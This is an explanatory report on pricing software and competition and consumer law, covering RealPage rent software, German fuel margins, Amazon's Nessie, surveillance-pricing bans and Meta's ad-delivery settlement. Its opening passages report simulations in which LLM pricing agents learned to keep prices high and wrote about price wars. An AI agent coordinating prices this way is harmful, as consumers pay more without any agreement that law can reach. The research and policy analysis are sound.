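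Fish and colleagues told the agents that earlier profit was always better than later profit. In theory, this impatience should make it harder to keep prices high, but the average price barely changed, from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents wrote about price wars more often than before. The instruction gave no discount rate, so this isn't an exact test of the theory, but it suggests that a sensible-looking change to an agent's instructions may not have the effect a company expects.

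The researchers repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2 and the instructions about profitability. The average price was 1.79, and the sellers earned a little under half of the extra profit available to a monopolist. High prices were therefore not unique to GPT-4, though GPT-5.2 earned less of that extra profit.

Another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, priced more competitively when Garra (2026) ran the same test in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*. With the instructions about profitability, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. With the instructions about lower prices, the average price was below the competitive level.

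Garra also tested ways to lower prices. Adding a warning to the instructions helped but didn't eliminate high prices. When the agents had the instructions about profitability, deducting expected legal damages from their profits brought prices close to the competitive level. This suggests that changing the objective may work better than adding a warning, at least for this model.

### Why the learning method matters

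In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) simulated a tougher market, in which two sellers offered identical goods and the cheaper seller won every customer. They paired seven standard learning methods with each other and with copies of themselves, and each pair competed for ten million periods. One method, UCB, kept prices near the ceiling when it faced a copy of itself. Of the 21 pairings that didn't include UCB, 20 ended up at competitive prices.

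Those seven methods did not include Q-learning. Calvano and colleagues had also tested Q-learning with identical goods, and profits still exceeded 77% on their scale. The two studies set up their markets differently, but together they suggest that the learning method can matter as much as the type of market.

The same language model can also produce quite different prices depending on how a company uses it. In the tests by Bichler and colleagues, agents that received the full history of both sellers' prices and set a new price every period could keep prices high against copies of themselves. Agents that received only summaries of their own profits and made a new pricing plan less often, such as every 25 periods, moved towards competitive prices. An inspector who knew only which model a shop used and what instructions the model had received could therefore miss what was keeping prices high.

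Some pricing programs ignore competitors, and this can raise prices by accident. Suppose both shops in the earlier example try out higher and lower prices, and their experiments happen to move together. When shop A raises its price by £1, it loses two sales because of its own increase and gains one because of shop B's. If shop A's software ignores shop B, the software will estimate that each £1 increase loses only one sale. It will then set the price at £5, the price a cartel would choose.

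In *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, Wu and Zeevi (2026) show that sellers can't rely on this mistake. Their model used a similar demand formula but added random variation in sales. If the sellers kept experimenting independently, prices converged on the competitive level. If they experimented too little, prices could settle at a range of levels, some competitive and others close to a cartel's. A seller that took its rivals' prices into account earned more than one that ignored them, so profit-seeking companies have a reason to correct the mistake.

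### When prices change at different times

Most simulations have both sellers change their prices at the same moment, which is unusual in real shops. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) varied how often two Q-learning sellers updated their prices at the same time. The results depended on what information each program had about the other's prices.

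Programs with no memory kept prices high only if they usually updated together. The two shops help explain why. If both raise their price from £3.33 to £5, each earns £25 and its software records that the higher price worked. If only one does, its profit falls to £16.67 and its software records that the higher price didn't work.

Programs given only the other seller's average price since their own last update also had difficulty keeping prices high unless both programs updated at the same time. Programs given the other seller's current price usually kept prices high regardless of when they updated. Conjeaud and colleagues therefore suggest limiting how easily sellers can collect each other's current prices.

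Petrol stations illustrate the trade-off. Since 2001, Western Australia has required them to change their prices once a day, all at the same time, to help drivers compare. Conjeaud and colleagues say most academic research links this rule to higher prices and tacit collusion (coordination without an agreement). Germany also publishes petrol prices but lets stations change them at any time, and a study of that policy found it increased competition. However, German stations can still see one another's current prices, and that was the condition under which the simulated programs kept prices high.

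### German petrol stations

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied what happened to the stations' margins, the difference between what stations charge for fuel and what they pay for it.

No public record listed which stations used the software, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in the pricing patterns that software tends to produce. Most of these changes happened around the time the software became widely available.

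Comparing stations that adopted the software with those that didn't could be misleading, because a station might adopt it when its local market was already changing. The researchers therefore used decisions by the brands' headquarters to predict which stations would adopt it. A national decision is less likely to reflect local conditions, although it could still affect margins in ways unrelated to the software, such as through better management.

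The 2020 working paper by Assad and colleagues reports the following average changes in margins:

| Local market | Change in margins after adoption |
|---|---|
| One station, no local competitor | No increase |
| Stations with local competitors | +9% |
| Two stations, one adopts | No change |
| Two stations, both adopt | +28% |

Margins rose only when both competitors had the software, as would be expected if it weakened competition. If the software had raised margins simply by predicting demand better, stations without competitors should have benefited too. If it had made each station better at competing, one adopter out of two might have been enough to change the market's margins.

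A 28% increase in a station's margin raises the pump price by a much smaller percentage. If a station made 8 cents on a litre that sold for €1.50, its margin would rise by about 2.2 cents, or 1.5% of the price. A driver would struggle to notice this among ordinary price changes, although it would add about €22 to the cost of every 1,000 litres.

This is probably the best field evidence that pricing software can weaken competition between sellers, but it doesn't show how, because the researchers observed prices and not the programs. The programs may have learned to respond to price cuts, as those in the simulations did, or both stations may have bought software from the same supplier. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) discusses how a supplier could coordinate prices in a hub-and-spoke arrangement, even if its customers never deal with one another.

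### How shared rent software works

The clearest example of a hub is software that recommends rents to many competing landlords. The best-known supplier in the US is RealPage, which has faced lawsuits from tenants and the federal government. The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) estimates that nearly a quarter of US rentals in multifamily housing, mostly blocks of flats, use a RealPage pricing algorithm.

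The industry calls this kind of pricing "revenue management" (McQuade, 2025). Landlords supply information about their buildings, and the software uses it to estimate demand and recommend a rent for each flat. According to the Roosevelt Institute's *Algorithmic Price Fixing and Housing Justice*, which draws on investigative reporting, the information includes occupancy, renewals, discounts and the rents other landlords on the platform charge.

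Data from other landlords can include information that public adverts leave out. Suppose a landlord advertises flats at $2,000 a month but also gives new tenants an unadvertised free month, so the real rent over a year is $1,833 a month. A landlord across the street sees only the $2,000, but software with data from both buildings can account for the discount. It might recommend that the second landlord lower the rent to compete. If the first landlord stops giving discounts, the software might recommend that the second do the same.

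A property manager can read and reject each of these recommendations, unlike the output of a strict backend optimiser. Accounts differ on how often managers accept them. Former RealPage employees told the news organisation ProPublica in 2022 that landlords adopted as many as 90% of the suggested rents, while RealPage has said that the average acceptance rate for new leases is below 50%.

Even an accurate acceptance rate would be hard to interpret. If a manager plans to charge $1,900, the software suggests $2,000, and he then charges $1,980, this may count as a rejection even though the software raised the rent by $80. Another manager might accept the $2,000 suggestion because he had already planned to charge that much. Neither manager can tell from one recommendation whether the software is raising rents across the city.

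### What happened to US rents

*Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) compiles data on which US property managers used pricing software, along with rents and occupancy for individual buildings from 2005 to 2019. Managers with the software adjusted faster to the market, charging lower rents in downturns and higher rents in recoveries, so some tenants benefited.

To separate the effects of better forecasting from those of weaker competition, the researchers modelled how tenants choose between buildings. They used the model to calculate rents if every manager maximised its own profit, and rents if managers with the same software maximised their combined profit. In the two-shop example, a researcher who knew the demand formula could distinguish the two cases by price alone, because the price would be £3.33 under competition and £5 under joint pricing. Real rents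 fall somewhere in between and depend on many other things, so the researchers had to test statistically which explanation fitted better.

Joint pricing fitted the data better for managers who used the same software. The estimated effect was $25 per flat per month across 4.2 million flats, or about $1.26 billion a year. In slides on the FTC's website, Calder-Wang and Kim report no such pattern between users of different software, which helps to rule out a general trend towards higher rents and suggests that sharing a supplier matters. But the estimate in those slides is $53 a month, so the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Calder-Wang and Kim also warn that the results are "not forensic evidence of collusion or price fixing".

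*Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026) points out that pooling data can change prices even when every landlord still competes. If a landlord learns from the software that demand is stronger than he thought, he may raise the rent without expecting anyone else to follow. The model has to separate this effect from joint pricing, and the result depends on how well the model describes demand.

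Economists also disagree about how to interpret empty flats. Calder-Wang and Kim report that as the software spread, its users charged more and had lower occupancy, which usually happens when sellers hold back supply to keep prices up. But PYMNTS describes an argument by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol that a competitive landlord might also leave a flat empty for a while, because letting it today means giving up the chance to let it for more next month.

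The same argument suggests that landlords gain little from coordinating when their buildings are nearly full. Suppose a building with 100 flats has four empty, and ten tenants leave a competing building after a rent rise. The first building can take only four of them, so it poses little competitive threat even without coordination. This could explain why the $25 estimate is fairly small, but not why the pattern appeared only among managers who used the same software.

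More accurate forecasts can make high prices harder to sustain. Fisher (2025) describes theoretical models in which firms that predict a surge in demand are tempted to undercut a cartel price. In the two-shop example, suppose the 10 in the sales formula rises to 14 for one period. The joint price is now £7 and earns each shop £49, but a shop that undercuts earns £55.13. The gain from undercutting has almost doubled, to £6.13, while the later punishment is the same. To keep prices high, the shops now need to value next period's profit at at least 0.69 of today's, up from 0.53. Shops that change prices daily can still easily meet this condition, so better forecasts may do little to undermine high prices in markets where prices change often.

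### Amazon's Project Nessie

Software can also raise prices by predicting how competitors will react. In a September 2023 lawsuit, the FTC and a group of states alleged that Amazon did this with a secret algorithm called Project Nessie. According to the complaint, Nessie predicted which price rises other online shops would follow, and Amazon raised those prices and kept them high if the others followed. The complaint also alleges that this brought Amazon more than $1 billion, and that the company switched Nessie off during busy shopping periods, when it was likely to attract more attention.

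Such a prediction would help a shop decide whether to raise its price. Suppose both shops charge £3.33 and shop A is considering raising its price to £5. A's profit would rise from £22.22 to £25 if shop B followed, but fall to £16.67 if B kept its price the same. The rise is therefore worth trying if the chance of B following is more than two in three. If A could quickly reverse a failed rise, it could accept a lower chance.

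Many retailers use software that matches a competitor's price, which makes their reaction easy to predict. If shop B always matches shop A, then A's sales are 10 minus its price, and A's most profitable price is £5. Shop A can choose that price on its own and B's software only has to copy it, so neither program has to learn to punish a price cut.

Amazon says the FTC has grossly mischaracterised Nessie. It says the project was meant to stop its own price matching from pushing some prices unsustainably low, and that it scrapped the tool years ago because it didn't work as intended. The accounts overlap because a tool that stops prices from falling also keeps them higher than they would otherwise have been. The FTC and Amazon disagree about whether Amazon was correcting a fault in its own software or exploiting its competitors' software, and about how much customers paid as a result. The trial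 is due to begin in February 2027.

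## How competition and consumer law have responded to pricing software

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against price fixing, prohibits agreements but not high prices themselves, which is a problem when two programs learn to keep prices high without their owners agreeing on anything. The section applies whether or not a person read a price before it took effect, so if it fails here, it fails for another reason. This makes pricing a good test of whether laws about results work without a rule on human review.

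### Why an agreement matters

The Supreme Court has held since 1954 that parallel behaviour is not illegal in itself. A petrol station that raises its price after seeing a competitor do so is making its own decision, and a court could hardly order it to ignore the competitor's price. A claimant needs further evidence of an agreement, such as messages between the companies or a price rise that would have made no sense unless the others had promised to follow.

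The agreement doesn't have to be direct. In a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, competitors each make a deal with the same supplier, knowing that the others are doing so and that the arrangement depends on it. The two shops in the previous section could reach the joint price of £5 in several ways:

| How the shops reach £5 | Likely position under section 1 |
|---|---|
| The owners agree to charge £5 | Illegal |
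| Both give confidential sales data to one supplier, knowing the other does too, and its software recommends £5 | Disputed |
| Each uses its own software, and the two programs learn to charge £5 | Probably lawful |

Customers lose the same £19.44 each time.

Other US laws don't require an agreement, but they have limits. Section 2 of the Sherman Act covers monopolisation, so it is little use against two ordinary shops. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair methods of competition" and is the basis of the FTC's claim about Project Nessie. Only the FTC can enforce section 5, so customers can't sue under it.

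### How courts have divided

In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, guests alleged that several Las Vegas Strip hotels overcharged them after licensing pricing software from the same company. A district judge dismissed the case. On appeal, the guests dropped their claim that the hotels had conspired with one another and argued that the licences themselves restrained competition.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected this in August 2025. The licences didn't require hotels to charge the recommended prices, and the guests didn't allege that the software pooled the hotels' confidential information. On those facts, the hotels were much like competitors who happen to hire the same consultant. Because the guests had dropped the conspiracy claim, the court didn't decide when sharing software amounts to a conspiracy.

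Renters suing RealPage and its landlord customers got further. In December 2023, a federal judge in Tennessee let their main claims proceed, largely because each landlord had allegedly given RealPage private data knowing that its competitors were doing the same. He applied the "rule of reason", which requires claimants to show that an arrangement harms competition overall. A year later, a federal judge in Seattle let renters pursue similar claims against another software supplier, Yardi, under the stricter rule for price fixing, which makes an agreement illegal without proof of its effects.

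Yardi won a separate case in a California state court in 2025, after evidence indicated that its software didn't use competitors' confidential data to recommend rents. Albertson, Ensign and colleagues describe the courts' approaches as divergent in *DOJ's RealPage Settlement*, but part of the difference comes from the facts of each case. Claims have generally been stronger when the software combined competitors' private data.

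### The government's case against RealPage

The Justice Department and a group of states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six landlords in January 2025. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) sets out three claims:

- RealPage and the landlords unlawfully agreed to share sensitive data.
- They agreed to use software that they knew would align competitors' rents.
- RealPage used its huge store of data to monopolise the market for this kind of software.

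As part of its second claim, the department alleged that competitors' rents set a floor and a ceiling for each recommendation, and that the software could go above the ceiling but not below the floor. If competitors charged between $1,800 and $2,200, for example, it could recommend $2,300 but not $1,700.

RealPage settled in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing. The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) distinguishes between running the software to recommend a rent and training its models.

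| Part of the system | Main restriction |
|---|---|
| Recommending a rent | No private data from competing landlords, with narrow exceptions |
| Training the models | Competitors' private data must be at least 12 months old and not from a current lease |
| Geography | Existing models can't use this data to identify effects in areas smaller than a state, and new ones can't identify regional effects at all |
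| Floors and ceilings | Recommendations must be able to go as far below the floor as above the ceiling |
| Surveys | RealPage may not ring or email landlords to collect private data for recommendations |

One exception applies only when a building has less than two years of its own records and its owner has no comparable building. It allows the use of data from another landlord's building in a different metropolitan area.

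In the earlier example, a landlord advertised flats at $2,000 but gave new tenants a free month, so the real rent was $1,833. Software that sets rents in the building across the street can still use the advertised rent, but not the private lease records that show the real rent.

This removes information that competitors couldn't easily get for themselves, but they can still react to each other's advertised rents. In simulations by Conjeaud and colleagues, access to the other seller's current price was enough for programs to keep prices high. The restrictions may still matter, because Calder-Wang and Kim found signs of joint pricing only among landlords who used the same software.

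### What the monitor checks

A monitor chosen by the Justice Department and paid by RealPage will check compliance for three years, with a possible 18-month extension. RealPage must let the monitor inspect its code, along with documents showing how it trains its models and how the software determines rents. The monitor must report to the department every year, but the reports are confidential except in limited circumstances such as court proceedings.

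Oversight under the RealPage judgment is much closer to approving an optimiser's design than to reviewing its outputs. A monitor can establish a breach by finding that the software uses a competitor's current leases, without reading any of its recommendations. But the judgment doesn't specifically require the monitor to measure whether rents fall, and RealPage could comply with every restriction while tenants continued to pay rents above the competitive level.

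For five years, the department can ask the court for further measures if it decides that the judgment hasn't fully remedied the alleged violations. The judgment lasts seven years, though the department can end it after four.

A federal judge in North Carolina approved the government's settlement with RealPage in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). Earlier that month, the government had defended it against criticism from a group that favours tougher enforcement (Perlman, 2026, *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*). A judge reviewing such a settlement decides only whether it falls within a reasonable range of the public interest, so the approval doesn't establish that RealPage broke the law or that the restrictions will lower rents.

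### The other RealPage cases

The states that had sued alongside the Justice Department didn't join its settlement with RealPage. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that they have urged the court to reject the company's argument that the federal deal leaves nothing for them to pursue.

Some landlords have settled too. Greystar, which manages more than 820,000 rental units, agreed to pay nine states $7 million, according to Courthouse News. In July 2026 the government proposed a settlement with another landlord, Willow Bridge. The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) would bar the company from using software that requires it to accept recommended rents or rewards it financially for doing so.

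Renters have received the most money. In October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements of nearly $360 million in their class action (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). Calder-Wang and Kim estimated the software's effect on rents at about $1.26 billion a year, so the settlements equal roughly three and a half months of that effect, before legal fees. The comparison is approximate because the estimate may include buildings outside the case.

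The private settlements also limit what some public authorities can recover. According to Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*, a judge ruled that five attorneys general could still seek fines and court orders against RealPage and landlords, but not damages on behalf of residents.

These cases support the view that existing law can reach pricing software without a rule on human review. They also show the main weakness of existing law, because the claims relied on evidence of shared private data and a common supplier. If each landlord had trained separate software on public rents, the renters would have had a much weaker case, even if they had paid the same rent.

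### Whether the right to say no is a defence

RealPage has argued that its customers "always have 100% discretion to accept or reject" a recommendation, as quoted in Patterson Belknap's *The Uncertain Fate of Algorithmic Pricing* (2026). In effect, the company is arguing that a human in the loop makes the decision. No court ruled on the argument in the Justice Department's case, because RealPage settled before trial.

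In other cases, the argument that users can ignore the software's recommendations has helped defendants, but not always enough to win. The hotels' freedom to do so counted in their favour in *Gibson*. In the renters' case, the same freedom didn't get the claims dismissed, but it was one reason the judge applied the rule of reason. The FTC and the Justice Department argued in 2024 that competitors can't lawfully agree to start from shared recommended prices, even if they often depart from them.

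A good reason not to treat the right to reject a recommendation as a complete defence is that the property manager reviewing a recommended rent of $2,000 has the job of protecting the landlord's income, not the tenant. If the software raises rents across the city, the manager has little reason to object and may not notice. Better training or more time for each review wouldn't change that.

RealPage's settlement with the Justice Department protects landlords' right to reject its price recommendations. RealPage can't obstruct landlords who override a recommendation, reward landlords for accepting one, or pay its own staff to persuade them to accept. But the ban on competitors' private data applies even if a landlord considers every recommendation carefully, so the Justice Department clearly didn't think the right to reject was enough.

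The settlement also does not require anyone to review each rent. RealPage may still offer an "auto-accept" feature as long as each landlord sets the limits. A landlord could tell the software to apply any change of up to 3%, and the software would then set most rents without anybody reading them. The settlement allows the software to act as a backend optimiser in this way because the protection comes from restricting its data and design.

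### New laws with different triggers

State and city lawmakers have tried to make these cases easier to bring. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, applies to every industry. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as one that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data to influence prices or other terms. Using one is illegal as part of an anticompetitive agreement, or if the user or supplier coerces someone into adopting its recommendation. The law also lets claimants start a case with less evidence that the defendants weren't acting independently.

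New York's section 340-b applies only to rental housing but is stricter. It prohibits landlords from setting rents on the recommendation of software that performs a "coordinating function", which broadly means combining and analysing data from several landlords. Albertson and colleagues point out that the law applies whether the data is public or private. RealPage's software could therefore comply with the federal settlement and still break New York law by using advertised rents.

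Cities have mostly targeted private data. Morgan Lewis' *Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Litigation Expands Under New State and Local Laws* (2026) lists 14 city and county laws. The first took effect in San Francisco in October 2024, and the last on the list, in Rockville, Maryland, takes effect in January 2027.

| Law | What triggers it | Does the landlord's right to reject help? |
|---|---|---|
| Sherman Act, section 1 | An agreement that restrains competition | Sometimes, as evidence against an agreement |
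| California, AB 325 | A shared algorithm using competitors' data, plus an agreement or coercion | Yes, against a claim of coercion |
| New York, section 340-b | Setting rent on a recommendation from software that combines landlords' data | Not if the landlord follows the recommendation |
| San Francisco | Using software that analyses competitors' private data to advise on rent or occupancy | Probably not |

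None of these laws requires a tenant to have seen the software's output. The San Francisco law comes closest to removing the agreement requirement, because a tenant can sue a landlord for using the prohibited software. Each month of use in each flat may count as a separate violation, with a penalty of up to $1,000. A landlord who used the software for 12 months in 200 flats could face penalties of up to $2.4 million, even if no one calculated how much each tenant overpaid.

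In the summer of 2026, tenants and the city of Providence, Rhode Island, brought several cases under these laws. Providence sued the company behind a block of flats. Morgan Lewis think the laws may offer claimants a simpler route than traditional competition law, but point out that subscribing to RealPage doesn't prove that a landlord used a prohibited feature. Software changes over time, so a case may depend on records of which data each building's software used and when.

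The new laws mostly don't cover the third version of the two-shop example, in which each shop has its own program and no one has agreed to anything or coerced anyone. AB 325 doesn't prohibit the shops' prices in that case. The housing laws could apply only if the shops were landlords and their software used the kinds of data those laws prohibit. A wider law would have to say when an independently chosen price is too high, which is difficult because competitive prices also rise when costs or demand rise.

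### Free speech and New York's rent law

RealPage sued to block New York's law in November 2025, a few weeks before it took effect, arguing that the First Amendment protects recommendations as speech. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, replied that the law regulates anticompetitive conduct. She argued that landlords who use the recommendations take part in a hub-and-spoke arrangement, according to MLex's *New York AG files reply supporting dismissal of RealPage's challenge* (2026).

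On 29 September 2026, Judge Valerie Caproni temporarily blocked the part of New York's law that prohibits landlords from setting rents based on software recommendations. *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test* (Devlin, 2026) explains that she treated the recommendations as commercial speech even though software generates them. New York therefore had to show a reasonable fit between the law and its aims, and she thought RealPage was likely to show that the state had failed to do so.

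The judge called her decision to block New York's rent software law a "close call", and Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law* reports that she considered RealPage only "marginally" likely to succeed. New York Attorney General Letitia James asked her to reconsider in October, and RealPage urged her to stand by the ruling, according to Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*. The injunction is preliminary, so New York could still win the case.

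If the reasoning survives, adding a person who reads each recommendation might make pricing software harder to regulate, because a recommendation that a landlord reads looks more like speech than a number that one program sends to another. The court hasn't decided that question, and states can still regulate what companies do. The Supreme Court has long treated ordinary price controls as rules about conduct, so a law about the rent a landlord charges may be easier to defend in court than one about the advice the landlord receives.

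### How common personalised pricing is

Competition law is little help against personalised pricing, because a single company can do it without any agreement. The practice doesn't always leave customers worse off.

Suppose an item costs a shop £6, and Ann would pay up to £12 for it and Bob up to £8. If the shop must charge one price, it makes a profit of £6 by selling only to Ann at £12, or £4 by selling to both at £8. It therefore charges £12, and Bob goes without. With personalised prices, it can also sell to Bob at £8. But if Bob would pay up to £10, the best single price for the shop is £10, which makes a profit of £8 from selling to both. Personalised prices would then raise Ann's price by £2 without lowering Bob's.

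Evidence of surveillance pricing is patchy. Neil Saunders, a retail analyst interviewed in Marketplace's *Why bans on surveillance pricing are gaining traction* (2026), thinks it isn't very widespread among mainstream retailers but is becoming more common. Shoppers can rarely tell when it happens, because each sees only the price in their own browser.

The clearest examples of pricing based on personal data involve location. Kim (2026), in *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data*, describes an investigation cited by New York City's council in which the same television cost $499 or $599 on Target's app depending on where the shopper was standing. Target paid $5 million in 2022 to settle a lawsuit by California prosecutors over location-based prices, so consumer law has provided at least one remedy. Smalley (2026), in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as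 momentum for bans grows nationwide*, describes a reporter who found lower prices for the same New York hotel rooms by making his browser appear to be in another city. A whistleblower's claim that a ride-hailing company charged people more when their phone batteries were low is much weaker evidence.

For a larger test, published in December 2025, the US non-profits Consumer Reports and the Groundwork Collaborative had 437 volunteers check the prices of the same products at the same time on the grocery delivery service Instacart. About three-quarters of the products appeared at more than one price, and some shoppers saw prices up to 23% higher than others did. Instacart said it had varied the prices at random and hadn't used personal data, and it ended its price tests later that month.

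The Instacart study is good evidence that people can pay different prices without knowing it, but not that the company based those prices on who they were. This matters legally because a ban on using personal data wouldn't cover random price tests. Yet the company could use their results to find out how much more customers will pay, then raise the price for everyone.

In August 2026 the FTC issued a draft policy statement, which explains how the agency intends to apply existing law but doesn't create a ban. In October it ordered nine companies, including Uber, Walmart and Target, to answer detailed questions about how they use personal data to set prices and pay. These orders may produce better evidence than shoppers can collect, because the companies know which data their software used.

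### A label or a ban

New York State took the lighter approach first, requiring disclosure. Since November 2025, many businesses that use personal data to set prices have had to display the words "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". The National Retail Federation, a trade group, challenged the law on free speech grounds, but a federal judge dismissed the case in October 2025. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *National Retail Federation v. James* (2025), the court held that the disclosure requirement was lawful and didn't need to pass a stricter constitutional test.

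The label works only if someone reads it and can act on it. Ann and Bob would see the same words beside £12 and £8. Neither would learn what the other paid or which data the shop used. Ann could shop elsewhere, but that wouldn't help if every shop displayed the same label. As Yeung argued about privacy notices, telling people about a practice doesn't necessarily let them avoid it. The label may be more useful to regulators and researchers, who can use it to decide which companies to investigate.

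New York City's council voted 44 to 5 on 12 November 2026 to ban businesses from using an algorithm and personal data to offer customers different prices for the same thing. The ban would cover prices online and in stores, and the city could fine companies up to $1,000 per violation. A company that broke the rule in 10,000 transactions could face fines of up to $10 million, even if no customer had noticed the price differences.

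The bans and the disclosure law are at different stages:

| Place | Rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York State | Label | In force since November 2025 |
| New York State | Ban | Legislature passed it in June 2026, but the governor hadn't signed it by mid-November |
| New York City | Ban | Council passed it on 12 November 2026, and it was awaiting the mayor's signature on 17 November |
| Seattle | Ban | Signed in October 2026 |
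| Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey | Bans | Enacted |

The city's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, welcomed the vote. A city bill becomes law after 30 days if the mayor neither signs nor vetoes it, and 44 votes would be more than enough to override a veto. The state bill is less certain. Smalley reports that campaigners worry Governor Kathy Hochul could weaken it even if she signs it.

Bans may also be more vulnerable in court than labels. Devlin thinks the RealPage ruling could affect personalised pricing laws too, especially those that may restrict pricing recommendations, though he says it is unclear whether these laws will hold up. If a company challenged New York City's ban, the city could argue that the ban concerns the prices companies offer customers, not the advice companies get from software. No court has yet decided whether that difference is enough.

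The city's ban exempts genuine discounts, including loyalty schemes and reductions for students and veterans. Without this exemption, the shop might have to stop selling to Bob at £8. But a shop could try to keep its personalised prices by advertising £12 to everyone and giving Bob a £4 discount based on his browsing history. The council allows only discounts that are "legitimate and transparent", so inspectors would need to find out who received the discount and why. They could detect a price difference by having several people order the same item at once, as the Instacart volunteers did, but they would need the company's records to prove that personal data caused it.

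## Unequal treatment in ad delivery, gig work and parcel delivery

The Instacart volunteers found price differences by checking the same products at the same time. Researchers had already used a similar method on Facebook's ad delivery, buying ads with identical settings and recording who saw them.

### Identical settings, different audiences

For *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook ads. To compare ads with different content, they ran them at the same time with the same budget and target audience. They usually chose clicks as the objective, so Facebook's software searched that audience for people it predicted would click.

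Facebook told advertisers the age, sex and region of the people their ads reached, but not their race. The researchers therefore used North Carolina voter records, which list each voter's race. They uploaded an audience of white voters from some regions and Black voters from others, so they could infer race from Facebook's regional figures. They couldn't classify the roughly 10% of people reached who were outside those regions. They ran each housing ad twice, swapping the two groups' regions the second time, so that a stronger interest in luxury flats in one city wouldn't be mistaken for a racial difference.

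The job ads covered 11 occupations. Ads for lumber industry jobs reached an audience over 90% male and over 70% white. Ads for janitors reached an audience over 65% female and over 75% Black. In the most extreme cases, ads for supermarket cashiers reached an 85% female audience and ads for taxi drivers a 75% Black one.

Some housing ads reached an audience that was over 72% Black, while others reached one that was 51% Black. The researchers also ran a generic ad that linked to Google, and its audience was about as heavily Black as that of the first group. Compared with that baseline, Facebook had steered the second group of ads away from Black users. An auditor who used 50% as the benchmark would have missed this and flagged the first group instead.

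Ali and colleagues found two causes of skewed ad delivery. One was that some people cost more to reach than others. When they ran the same ad with daily budgets from $1 to $50, the audience went from over 55% men at very low budgets to under 45% at high ones, probably because other advertisers bid more for women and an ad with a small budget loses the auctions to reach them.

The other cause was Facebook's own prediction of who would respond. To isolate it, the researchers made pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw a white square but software could still read the image. Among all US users, ads with stereotypically masculine pictures reached an audience about 58% male, compared with 44% for feminine ones, and the invisible versions produced similar results. Users couldn't see the invisible pictures, so their reactions to them couldn't have caused the difference.

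These results could occur without anyone intending them. The same process showed country music ads to an audience that was 80% white and hip-hop ads to one that was 13% white, which many people would consider good service. The researchers tested only their own ads, so they couldn't say how skewed the delivery of housing and job ads was in general.

Users see only their own ads and cannot tell which job ads other people were shown. An employer could see the split by sex for its own ad, but not by race, and had no similar ad to compare it with. Facebook could have made the comparison. When the US housing department, HUD, sued the company in 2019, Facebook replied that HUD had "no evidence" that ad delivery played a role in discrimination.

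### The settlement with Meta

An earlier settlement had stopped advertisers on Facebook from targeting housing, job and credit ads by age, sex or postcode. It did not address how Facebook itself chose which people in the targeted audience saw an ad. In June 2022 Meta, Facebook's parent company, settled with the government over those choices as well. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS) for housing ads. Meta later voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads.

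Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain how it works. VRS compares each group's share of an ad's views with its share of "eligible" views, meaning all the ad views that people in the target audience had on Meta's services in the past 30 days. This benchmark takes account of some groups using Facebook more than others. The variance is half the sum of the differences:

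variance = ½ × (|eligible share − actual share| for group 1 + the same for group 2 + …)

In a hypothetical example with four groups:

| Group | Share of eligible views | Share of this ad's views | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 50% | 62% | 12 points |
| Black | 20% | 12% | 8 points |
| Hispanic | 20% | 18% | 2 points |
| Other | 10% | 8% | 2 points |

The differences add up to 24 points, so the variance is 12%. To remove it, Meta would have to move 12 of every 100 views from white users to the other groups.

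VRS adjusts the advertiser's bid in the ad auction, raising it for some users and lowering it for others, depending on which change it predicts will reduce the variance. The program that adjusts the bids doesn't receive any individual's sex or race. Meta takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and postcodes, then gives the program overall results. VRS is a second backend optimiser, with a different objective from the one it is meant to correct, and nobody reads its bids either.

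The settlement set targets, rising in stages, for the share of housing ads with a variance of 10% or less. Meta pays the consultancy Guidehouse, with the government's consent, to check compliance. In an early report, Guidehouse found that 75.6% of ads met the 10% threshold for estimated race and 87.6% for sex. In a later report, it put the figures at 80.1% and 93.5%. For September to December 2023, Guidehouse reported 81.3% for race, just above the final target of 80.1%. Meta was in full compliance, although nearly one ad in five still exceeded the threshold for race.

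Guidehouse checked Meta's result only by recalculating the variance from totals that Meta supplied, and its figure matched. Imana and colleagues point out that Guidehouse didn't run test ads, had no access to Meta's internal data and received no information about costs.

### What the target leaves out

Imana and colleagues argue that Meta could meet the targets without helping the people the settlement was meant to protect. Suppose men and women have equal shares of the eligible views, but 600 men and 400 women see an ad, once each. The variance is 10%. Meta could reduce it to zero by showing the ad to 100 fewer men and showing it a second time to 100 of the women. Each sex would then have 500 views, but no additional woman would have seen the ad.

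The targets also count every ad equally. If 90 small ads get 1,000 views each and ten large ones get a million each, Meta could report 90% coverage by bringing only the small ads within the threshold, even though they account for less than 1% of the views.

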